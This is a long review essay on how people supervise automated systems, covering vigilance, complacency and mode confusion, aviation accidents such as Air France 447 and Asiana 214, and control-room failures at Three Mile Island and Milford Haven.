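Human-factors researchers call it "complacency" when people check a usually reliable machine less often than its possible failures warrant. Suppose a dispatcher's software has kept the network balanced for months, and she has gradually stopped comparing its readings with the meters. One night a sensor freezes. The software keeps using the old value, and she doesn't find out for two hours because she isn't checking the meter.

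Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on its silence, instead of checking the evidence oneself. Suppose the software advises the same dispatcher to open a switch. Her diagram shows that this would cut off a hospital, but she opens the switch because the software recommended it.

Complacency concerns how often an operator checks the meters, while automation bias concerns what she relies on to make a decision. The two overlap when a machine is silent. If she takes the lack of an alarm as proof that all is well and so doesn't check the meters, both terms apply.

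Gouraud and colleagues cite a study of American aviation incident reports in which investigators suspected over-reliance on automation. About 77 per cent of these incidents involved a probable failure of vigilance. This figure is weak evidence of how common complacency is, because someone who reads that a crew missed a fault will naturally suspect that the crew wasn't checking enough.

### When is it sensible to check less?

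Checking takes time that an operator could spend on other tasks, so it may be reasonable to check a reliable machine less often. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) acknowledge in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* that complacency can be a strategy for getting the best overall result from several tasks, though it sometimes ends in disaster. Missing a fault doesn't prove that the strategy was bad, because even a reasonable rate of checking can miss some faults.

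A calculation can show what sensible checking would look like. Suppose each check costs 1 unit of lost work, and an unnoticed fault costs 100 units an hour. If the operator checks every T hours, a fault will last T ÷ 2 hours on average before she finds it. Her average cost per hour is then:

cost = 1 ÷ T + (faults per hour) × 100 × T ÷ 2

| Hours between checks | Cost with one fault per 200 hours | Cost with one fault per 800 hours |
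|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 2.13 | 0.63 |

When faults become four times rarer, the best interval between checks doubles, from two hours for the less reliable machine to four for the more reliable one. Even an operator who keeps to this schedule will notice the average fault on the more reliable machine two hours late, and an investigator could easily mistake this delay for carelessness.

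To show that an operator checked too little, researchers would need to know how often she looked, how often faults occurred, how much effort checking took, and how much harm a missed fault would do. Eye-tracking records could show how often she looked. The evidence would be especially strong if she kept checking at the same interval after the machine became less reliable or a missed fault became more harmful, or if she still ignored the gauges when she had nothing else to do.

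Parasuraman and colleagues' results leave open whether people who check a machine less are making a sensible trade-off. People monitored well when they had no other task, which fits such a trade-off. But someone whose machine is always poor has at least as much reason to check it as someone whose machine is poor only half the time. If the first person checks less, the trade-off is hard to defend. We can't tell from detection rates alone how often either person looked.

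### Mind wandering under automation

Even an operator who looks at a display regularly may be thinking about something else. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler had pilots fly an approach in a simulator and asked them at intervals what was on their minds. When automation left the pilots with nothing to do, they tended to think about things unrelated to the flight rather than plan ahead.

In a 2018 experiment, Gouraud and colleagues tested whether people's minds wander because they trust the machine. Sixteen people supervised an autopilot as it steered an unmanned aircraft around 67 groups of obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong way around the obstacles 27 times in one session and 5 times in another. About every two minutes, a second screen showed participants a question about where their attention had been.

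Unrelated thoughts made up 30 per cent of reports in the first ten minutes and 47 per cent in the last ten. The number of autopilot errors made no reliable difference to mind wandering, even though participants trusted the error-prone autopilot less and found it more demanding to supervise. This counts against the idea that minds wander mainly because people trust the machine. However, with only 16 participants, the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

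When their minds wandered, people also had smaller pupils and rated the task as less demanding, so some low workload ratings coincided with inattention.

Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar job, with long intervals between the moments when they have to act. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, cite an analysis of one advanced system in which drivers had to intervene once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles an hour, that is once every two and a half to four hours, much longer than Mackworth's participants took to start missing skips.

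McWilliams and Ward reviewed experiments on partly automated driving, excluding those in which drivers could do something else, such as use a phone. Drivers generally felt less engaged after automated driving, and in one study they reported more mind wandering than after manual driving. They also tended to react more slowly to emergencies as a drive went on, and more slowly than people who had been driving manually. Other tasks can't easily explain these results, which McWilliams and Ward attribute to underload. In their account, performance is best at a moderate load and worse when load is very low or very high.

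The curve is a convenient summary, but it doesn't explain why performance falls at the low end. Boredom, mind wandering and shrinking capacity would all produce the same shape. The curve is also hard to use in design, because nobody can predict where its peak lies for a particular driver on a particular road.

### Can training or motivation prevent the decrement?

If people's attention drifts because they don't realise how badly they are doing, telling them should help. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) asked students to press a key when they saw a 0 among Ds and backward Ds. Each character appeared for 40 milliseconds. After every 90 characters, the task paused for ten seconds, during which some students saw their accuracy and others saw only a countdown.

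In the first experiment, 595 students did the task for nine minutes. Without feedback, sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations between the first and last blocks, but with feedback it hardly changed. In a second, 18-minute experiment, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and 0.40 with it.

Robison and colleagues take this as evidence against depletion, because both groups had the same amount of rest and feedback can't refill an exhausted resource. The argument is strong but not conclusive, because feedback might have led students to put a larger share of their remaining resources into the task, which would hide the depletion for a while.

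In a third experiment, at a more selective university, feedback made no difference, and sensitivity fell whether or not students received it. Motivation also declined by about the same amount in every group. When Robison and colleagues combined their data, they found that feedback had helped mainly students with lower scores on reasoning tests. They suggest that the others were already good at keeping track of their own performance. They had not planned this analysis, so the explanation needs a direct test.

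Other attempts to improve vigilance have also had partial success. Rewards for good performance have helped people do better and stay engaged for longer. Soldiers who trained with feedback to detect roadside bombs later did better than soldiers who trained without it, but their performance still declined over time. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could recognise the signals automatically, and found that their performance did not decline over time. This fits the idea that a familiar pattern takes up little working memory. However, operators can't practise recognising faults that nobody has foreseen.

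In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) argue that training and motivation can't reliably overcome the limits of attention. They cite a review that found that performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. Experience made the decline smaller among lifeguards but didn't remove it. Even experienced meditators, who have practised controlling their attention, eventually get worse.

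Sharpe and colleagues suspect that attention has a biological limit, although they accept that the evidence doesn't establish one. They acknowledge that motivation has a modest effect and that experienced operators sometimes compensate with their knowledge of the situation. They conclude that designers shouldn't assume a trained and willing operator will keep noticing rare faults for hours, which is easier to defend than the claim about biology.

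Feedback would also be difficult to provide in a control room. Robison and colleagues could tell students how many zeros they had missed because the computer had a record of every zero. In a control room, software that could detect the faults a dispatcher missed would already have raised the alarm itself. Rest breaks don't require a record of missed faults, and they worked well in Mackworth's test, but Sharpe and colleagues report that the field still has no agreed standard based on vigilance research for how long someone should monitor without a break.

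## What has aviation learned from automated flight?

Researchers can compare the laboratory findings with real emergencies in aviation. Airline pilots have supervised reliable automation for decades, and flight recorders let investigators reconstruct what a crew did almost second by second.

### A runway change during descent

In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Earl Wiener (1989) reported a three-year study of pilots at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, which was much more automated than their previous aircraft. The pilots were enthusiastic about the 757 but had mixed feelings about their workload. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener added that automation could raise or lower workload, and that crews spent less time looking outside when near an airport.

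A flight management computer saves pilots work during the cruise, when they have little to do, but can add work near landing, when they are busy. Suppose a controller changes a crew's runway ten minutes before landing. In an older airliner, the pilots would tune another radio beacon, take out another chart and steer. In an automated one, a pilot also has to find the right page on the computer, select the new approach, delete any leftover points from the old route and check the new target heights and speeds. The other pilot should then check the entries. If this takes 90 seconds at 240 knots, the aircraft covers six nautical miles while both pilots may be looking down.

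In *Clumsy Use of Technology*, Woods, Dekker and colleagues credit Wiener with the term "clumsy automation". Balfe and her colleagues considered applying that label to route-setting software on the railways. The safety guide *Cockpit Automation* warns that a late runway change creates intense workload and that crews may enter the wrong data. It suggests switching to basic modes, in which a pilot dials in a heading or an altitude and the aircraft follows it. The crew can reprogram the computer later, or not at all.

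Wiener relied mainly on what pilots told him, but a simulator experiment supports the same conclusion. Airline crews flew a mission in either a traditional DC-9 or the MD-88, its automated successor. The MD-88 crews rated their workload higher and did no better on any measure, although the differences in performance were small.

### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with a given instruction. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain that people make mode errors when they do what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. A word processor changes mode only when the user changes it, but a flight management system can change mode on its own when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. It also gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude, each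 with its own rules.

Sarter and Woods give the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore as an example. The aircraft was in "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the autopilot lowers the nose to maintain speed. A pilot could select this mode, but it also came on if he chose a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know he was that close, and so had no reason to look for a change of mode. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to respond.

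Displays can make it easy to mistake one mode for another. In one cockpit, pilots used the same window to enter either a descent angle or a vertical speed, so 2.5 degrees looked almost the same as 2,500 feet per minute. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree angle means a descent of about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who intended that angle but was in vertical-speed mode would descend about four times too fast.

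In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) tested whether pilots would notice that the aircraft was in the wrong descent mode. Twelve active airline pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator and asked for the angle mode. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered the vertical-speed mode instead. Ten of the twelve didn't detect the steep descent until the aircraft had strayed well below its path. Like a pilot who presses the wrong button by accident, they thought they had the right mode.

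Sarter and Woods also tested 20 pilots on a Boeing 737 trainer, 14 who had experience with the aircraft's automation and six who were finishing their training on it. Most managed routine tasks such as changing the route. But when asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power. Below 64 knots, it would have pushed the throttles forward again after the pilot pulled them back. Only three pilots could name all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode. When the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display where the indications had disappeared.

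The takeoff result comes from what pilots said, so some might have coped if the throttles had moved under their hands. Still, the pilots knew how to operate the system in normal conditions but had gaps in their knowledge of what it would do in abnormal ones.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012, after searchers had recovered the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres.

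The captain had gone to rest shortly after two in the morning, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. His colleague had 6,547. They were crossing a region of storms at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

| Time | Aircraft and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. The left-hand speed display falls from about 275 knots to 60. The stall warning sounds briefly. | The pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up. |
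| 2:10:16 | The nose rises to 11 degrees within ten seconds. | His colleague says "we've lost the speeds" and begins reading out failure messages. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing. | The colleague has noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds continuously. | The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps pulling. His colleague is calling the captain. |
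| 2:11:42 | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The stall warning stops after 54 seconds. | The captain returns. |
| 2:12:02 | The engines are near idle. | The co-pilots say they have no valid displays. The pilot flying then lowers the nose, and the stall warning returns. |
| 2:13:32 | The aircraft is approaching 10,000 feet. | The pilot flying soon tells his colleague to take the controls. |
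| 2:14:28 | The recording ends. | |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, which they learn to do in their first hours of training. This crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds to respond after the autopilot disconnected.

The pilots had to take over stall prevention as well as steering. The Airbus's computers normally stop a pilot from stalling it, but without reliable speed readings they switched to "alternate law", which lacks this protection. The roll controls also became more direct, and the pilot flying was immediately absorbed in keeping the wings level. The nose would have stayed roughly level if he had done almost nothing to raise or lower it.

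The crew also had to find the cause for themselves. The computers had detected that the speed readings were inconsistent, but the screen that lists failures showed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. One message gave a maximum speed but none gave a minimum, which could have led the pilots to fear flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars showing a pilot where to steer, vanished and reappeared several times, and at one stage it indicated that the nose should go up.

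Then the stall warning became misleading. When measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle readings that the warning depended on, and the warning stopped. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling up again, which silenced it.

The evidence for a failure of situation awareness is very strong. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The crew never identified the stall, and they don't seem to have foreseen that a steep climb at that height would use up their speed. The evidence for overload is good but less direct, because investigators could not measure the crew's workload after the crash. The BEA infers overload from the alarms, the disorganised reading of messages, and the way the co-pilots stopped telling each other what they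 were trying to do.

The recordings give much less support to the idea that the pilots had stopped paying attention. They had discussed the weather, turned to avoid some of it, and warned the cabin crew about turbulence. The airspeed readings failed at almost the same moment as the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots didn't miss a slowly developing fault. Their trouble began when they took over, and neither had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude.

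The faulty speed readings that began the emergency lasted about a minute at most. The BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise, and found that those crews hadn't used the emergency manoeuvre either. Almost all who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. Those flights ended safely, so these reactions alone can't explain the crash. The difference was the pilot's persistent pulling back on the stick. The BEA could only list possible reasons for this, including his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud and his being too overloaded to make sense of the situation.

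### Asiana 214

The Air France pilots knew that the autopilot had disconnected, but the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 wrongly believed that automation was controlling their speed. On 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the US NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

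The 777's autothrottle normally keeps the aircraft at a chosen speed, but Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, describes an exception called "hold". If a pilot moves the throttles by hand in certain circumstances, the motors that drive them disengage, and the throttles stay wherever the pilot leaves them. Boeing wanted to let pilots adjust the power briefly without switching the autothrottle off.

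During the descent, the pilot pulled the throttles back to idle to correct an unexpected climb, and the autothrottle went into hold. The crew could still have restored speed control, because the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode if both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time, with the autopilot off. The pilot flying asked for "flight director off", but the NTSB established that the crew left one on throughout. Some pilots routinely switched both off and on again, although the 777's manuals didn't mention the practice.

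At about 500 feet, the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute with its engines still idling. The pilot monitoring called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots and added power, but too late.

Asiana argued that its pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep them fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. KQED reported that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Asiana had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the NTSB partly agreed. It listed the system's complexity and its poor description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training as contributing factors. It attributed the crash mainly to the crew, who had mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, failed to monitor airspeed adequately and taken too long to abandon the landing.

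Both explanations are needed. The mistaken belief explains the idle throttles, and it may also have made checking the airspeed seem less urgent, as in other cases of complacency. But airspeed on final approach is too important to leave unchecked, however reliable the autothrottle has been. Checking it would have revealed the error even if neither pilot knew what "hold" meant.

### Which flying skills fade?

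After accidents like these, people often say that pilots have forgotten how to fly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots. The seven captains and nine first officers averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each pilot flew a full simulator with different amounts of automation while researchers scored them. A second pilot carried out routine instructions but offered no advice.

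The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. While descending towards the airport without the autopilot or flight director, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses and five of 48 altitudes. They had more trouble with speed, particularly when they abandoned a landing and climbed away. In that phase, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with one of the two hand-flying arrangements. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all these aids off.

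The pilots were much weaker at the thinking that goes with hand-flying. When they had to navigate by radio beacon, without the flight management computer, 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height. They could still tune the equipment, but they neglected to keep consulting the chart and work out what had to happen next, which the computer normally does for them.

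The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after disabling the system that would have announced them:

| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Flew off course or nearly stalled | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Wrong heading | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeeds wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France 447, and 15 of these very experienced pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Fourteen of the 16 then lowered the nose, which the Air France pilot had not done, but only five added power. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

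The experiment measured each pilot only once, so it doesn't show directly that anyone's skills had declined. Casner and colleagues infer the decline from the pilots' reports of thorough early training and little recent practice. The inference fits a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. The pilots kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of their position.

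Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggest that pilots can keep their thinking skills by following along while the computer works, and that some have fallen out of the habit. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who are less interested in navigation might also daydream more and make more mistakes, regardless of how automation had affected them.

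### Do the remedies work?

Before either accident, airlines had begun training crews to work together. This training, called crew resource management (CRM), covers how pilots share tasks, speak up and make decisions. Wiener thought automated cockpits needed more of it, because a few keystrokes by one pilot, unseen by the other, can change what the aircraft will do. A 2001 review led by the psychologist Eduardo Salas found that CRM training generally changed crews' behaviour in the intended way, but couldn't establish whether it made flying safer.

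The co-pilots of Air France Flight 447 had taken courses in crew resource management (CRM), which teaches crews to communicate and share work. They divided the work sensibly at first, then lost coordination within a minute. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, noted that no required course prepared two co-pilots to manage without their captain, and that instructors had no common standard for judging CRM skills. One accident can't show that the training is useless, since crews who cope well rarely appear in accident reports.

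Airlines have also redefined the second pilot's job. The BEA used the old title, "pilot not flying", and the NTSB used the newer one, "pilot monitoring". The pilot monitoring must watch the flight path and call out deviations. Asiana 214 had a pilot monitoring, but nobody made the expected callouts at 500 feet. A new title doesn't remove the limits on attention that earlier experiments found, and Casner and colleagues wonder whether people can become much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

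In 2013 the FAA urged US airlines to let pilots fly manually more often when conditions allow. Its 2022 guidance on flight-path management treats hand-flying, monitoring and the use of automation as parts of the single task of controlling the aircraft's path and energy. Controlling path and energy seems a better aim than hand-flying for its own sake, because a pilot who follows the flight director's computed guidance by hand practises moving the controls but not deciding where to steer.

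There is little direct evidence that extra practice helps. Casner and colleagues found no reliable link between recent practice and hand-flying performance, but so few of their pilots practised without any aids that the comparison could hardly have revealed one. More worryingly, the seven pilots who had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better on the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures. The BEA had similarly criticised Air France's simulator exercise on unreliable speeds, which produced no failure messages, whereas the real fault produced many. Trainees also knew roughly what was coming. Practice would probably be more useful if crews did not know that a fault was coming and had to work out what it was.

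Accident counts are too low to settle the question. If a region averages four fatal accidents a year, chance alone will typically move the total up or down by about two. It could take many years to detect the effect of a training rule that prevented one accident in four.

### Has automation made flying less safe?

Commercial flying became much safer over the decades in which automation went from simple autopilots to computers that can manage most of a flight. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight, worldwide, fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly a 39-fold improvement overall.

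The trend can't show how much of the improvement automation caused, because engines, weather radar, collision warnings, air traffic control and training also improved. But if automation had made flying much more dangerous, these other changes would have had to far outweigh the harm. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008), a report devoted to the problems of automation, still calls it "very positive for safety". Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating Risks* also lists better safety among the benefits cockpit automation has brought, alongside drawbacks such as mode confusion.

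The claim probably survives because accident reports cover the crashes that automation contributes to but not the ones it prevents. If automation prevented 30 crashes in a decade and contributed to five, investigators would publish five reports about confused crews, and nobody would write about the 30 flights that landed normally. Accidents such as Air France 447 show how automation can fail people, but they are very poor evidence of whether airlines should have less of it.

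### One pilot in the cruise

This good record comes from automation and two pilots together. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would stay at the controls for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. European rules already let a pilot take a controlled rest in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes. The proposal would allow two hours or more.

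The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study whether flying with one pilot at work would be as safe as flying with two. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently show that it would be. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency needed more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead.

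A pilot flying alone has no one to check her decisions. In a simulator experiment, one pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion while the other was resting, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could replace a colleague's judgement across the whole job. A second pilot can also notice when the first falls ill, which took about 90 seconds on average in one simulation. Sensors that track eyes and heartbeats are so far less reliable at this, especially when a pilot is only partly incapacitated.

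Waking the other pilot doesn't solve the problem immediately, because people can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, a condition called sleep inertia. The trial procedure barred the woken pilot from taking part in decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants found this rule hard to follow, especially when the woken pilot was the captain. Air France 447 fell into the sea in less than four and a half minutes. Its captain was back in the cockpit within two minutes but couldn't work out what was happening.

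The comparison is a little unfair to the manufacturers, because their proposal requires an autopilot that keeps working after a system failure. They also hadn't given the researchers full details of the new equipment. Some simulator results were reassuring. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut a rest period short, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

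## What has process control learned from automated plants?

Process control is the work of running refineries, chemical works, power stations and similar plants, where computers make most of the routine adjustments. Like an airline crew in cruise, control-room operators supervise equipment that nearly always works and take over when it doesn't. Unlike a crew in mid-air, they can usually shut the plant down, but only if they realise in time that something is wrong.

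### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument for why the operator's job is so hard. A designer thinks operators are unreliable and wants to replace them, so he automates every task he can specify precisely. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and he may have given little thought to helping her with them.

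Once a plant is automated, the operator's remaining work is mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill at the controls. When experienced operators move a plant to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. Operators lose this skill without practice, so one who has spent years watching a computer may control the plant like a beginner. If the temperature starts to swing after she takes over, she will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or she has overcorrected. She is also probably taking over because something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal running does.

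An operator has to understand how the plant behaves to devise a response to a fault she hasn't met before. Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and that they recall it easily only if they use it often. In the early 1980s, many of the people watching automated plants had once run them by hand, but the next generation would not have that experience.

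Casner and colleagues' tests of airline pilots support her more strongly on cognitive skills than on manual ones. However, those pilots had learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation, so the tests can't show what happens to people who never learned manual control.

### The operator's picture of the plant

An operator controlling a plant keeps more in her head than the latest readings. She might know that a tank will be full at about ten past three, that she has decided to start the spare pump before then, and that she left a valve half open because the temperature swings when it is fully open. Bainbridge describes this picture as the results of predictions and decisions that will be useful later. It takes time to build, so operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

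An operator who takes over from software gets the readings immediately but has to work out what is happening in the plant. If an alarm leaves her five minutes to act and she needs fifteen to work that out, she will have to decide before she understands the situation. This may help explain the loss of understanding that Endsley and Kiris found.

Bainbridge's advice therefore depends on how quickly a failure develops and how easily the plant can stop:

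| Situation | What she recommends |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can wait several minutes | The operator can work out what is happening and shut down by hand |
| The failure develops faster than that | Thoroughly practised responses may buy time, with automation doing whatever the operator can't do fast enough |
| The failure takes a few seconds and gives no warning | Respond automatically, or don't build the plant if a failure would be unacceptable |

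A company installs a computer because it makes some decisions better and faster than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. She can't repeat the calculation in time, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If she disagrees with the computer, it isn't obvious whose decision should stand. Requiring her to write down the readings may not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

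Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies and her own observations; she did not test automated plants against manual ones. Some of the studies she cites complicate her argument. In one pair of experiments, people performed better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Her premises about practice and memory are well supported, though, and they imply that the most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, because operators get so little practice from their normal work.

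*The ironies of human factors*, a 2025 response to Bainbridge, extends the criticism to human-factors specialists. It objects that they treat variation in how people work as a weakness to control, although few of their own solutions would work without people's ability to adapt.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down automatically after its normal supply of feedwater failed. A relief valve had opened to let out excess pressure, as designed, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

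President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* describes a control room whose instruments could easily mislead the people using them:

| What operators could see | What was happening |
|---|---|
| A light indicating that the relief valve had closed | The control system had sent the signal to close it, but the valve was still open |
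| A high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure | The reactor was losing water, while steam elsewhere in the circuit pushed water up into the tank |
| Separate readings for pressure and temperature | The two readings together meant that the cooling water was turning to steam |
| Emergency feedwater pumps running | Closed valves kept the water from the steam generators for the first eight minutes |

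The emergency cooling system came on automatically. But the pressuriser's level was rising, and the operators, who had learned to keep it from filling completely, cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was later uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The Commission concluded that leaving the cooling system at full flow would have prevented this, even with the valve stuck open.

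At Three Mile Island, the automatic system responded correctly, but the operators overruled it because they misunderstood the state of the plant. The accident is therefore an odd example of people failing to take over from a machine.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident. The Kemeny Commission notes that the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit, even on ordinary days, so operators could infer little from seeing alarms lit on the panel.

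For *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980), Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues built a full-scale photographic model of the control panels and had the crew walk through what they had done. They found that a short operator standing at the front panels couldn't see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels to make up for poor labelling.

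But the alarm flood can't explain the whole accident, because it came in the first minutes and the misunderstanding about the valve lasted more than two hours. Malone and colleagues examined the first 150 minutes, until the core became uncovered. The four people on the control-room shift had over 30 times as long to work out what was wrong as the crew of Air France 447. Once they believed the valve was closed, they could fit the other readings to that belief, and the extra time didn't correct it.

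Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the operators. Some called operator error the fundamental cause. The Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but attributed those actions to poor training, confusing procedures and the control room. Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors were not due to any deficiencies in the operators.

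An earlier incident is the best evidence against blaming this crew. In September 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because the pressuriser level was rising. There was no serious damage, because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, he asked for operators to be given clear instructions, but none followed. Two crews making the same mistake doesn't prove that every crew would have, but it makes individual carelessness a much less convincing explanation.

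### Milford Haven

The alarms at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, went on for much longer. On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire in one of its units. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, running. The outlet valve on one of that unit's vessels was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel but couldn't get out, and it eventually overloaded the system that carried waste gas to the flare. A corroded pipe in that system broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. The explosion and fires injured 26 people.

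The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the explosion. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a five-hour barrage of alarms before it. In the last 11 minutes, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also criticises the control-panel graphics, which gave no overview of the process. Operators could look at individual vessels but had no simple way to see that more liquid was entering the unit than leaving it. HSE recommended displays that summarised these balances where appropriate.

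The last 11 minutes came after several hours of trouble, during which staff had time to shut the unit down. HSE lists their attempts to keep it running as a separate failing. But the alarms may have made the decision to shut down harder, because each one drew attention to a local problem when the operators needed to consider the whole unit.

### Why an alarm flood is hard to read

Suppose an operator gets 300 alarms in ten minutes. The arithmetic is simple:

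600 seconds ÷ 300 alarms = 2 seconds per alarm

In two seconds, the operator might read a short message and silence the alarm, but she couldn't find the cause, choose a response and check that it had worked. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' organisation, assumes that these steps take an average of ten minutes in normal operation. At that rate, 300 alarms would take her 50 hours.

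Many of the operator's 300 alarms share a cause. One failed pump might cause low flow in a pipe, a falling level in the next vessel and a high temperature in the one after, each with its own alarm. But she has to recognise the pattern, and the alarm that would help her most may already have scrolled off the screen.

### What deserves an alarm?

Two documents have shaped how companies try to prevent alarm floods. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, and ISA-18.2 is an American standard. Both treat an alarm as a request for action, so if a pump starts when it should, the system can record the event without sounding an alarm. For this reason, the current edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), deals with alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms.

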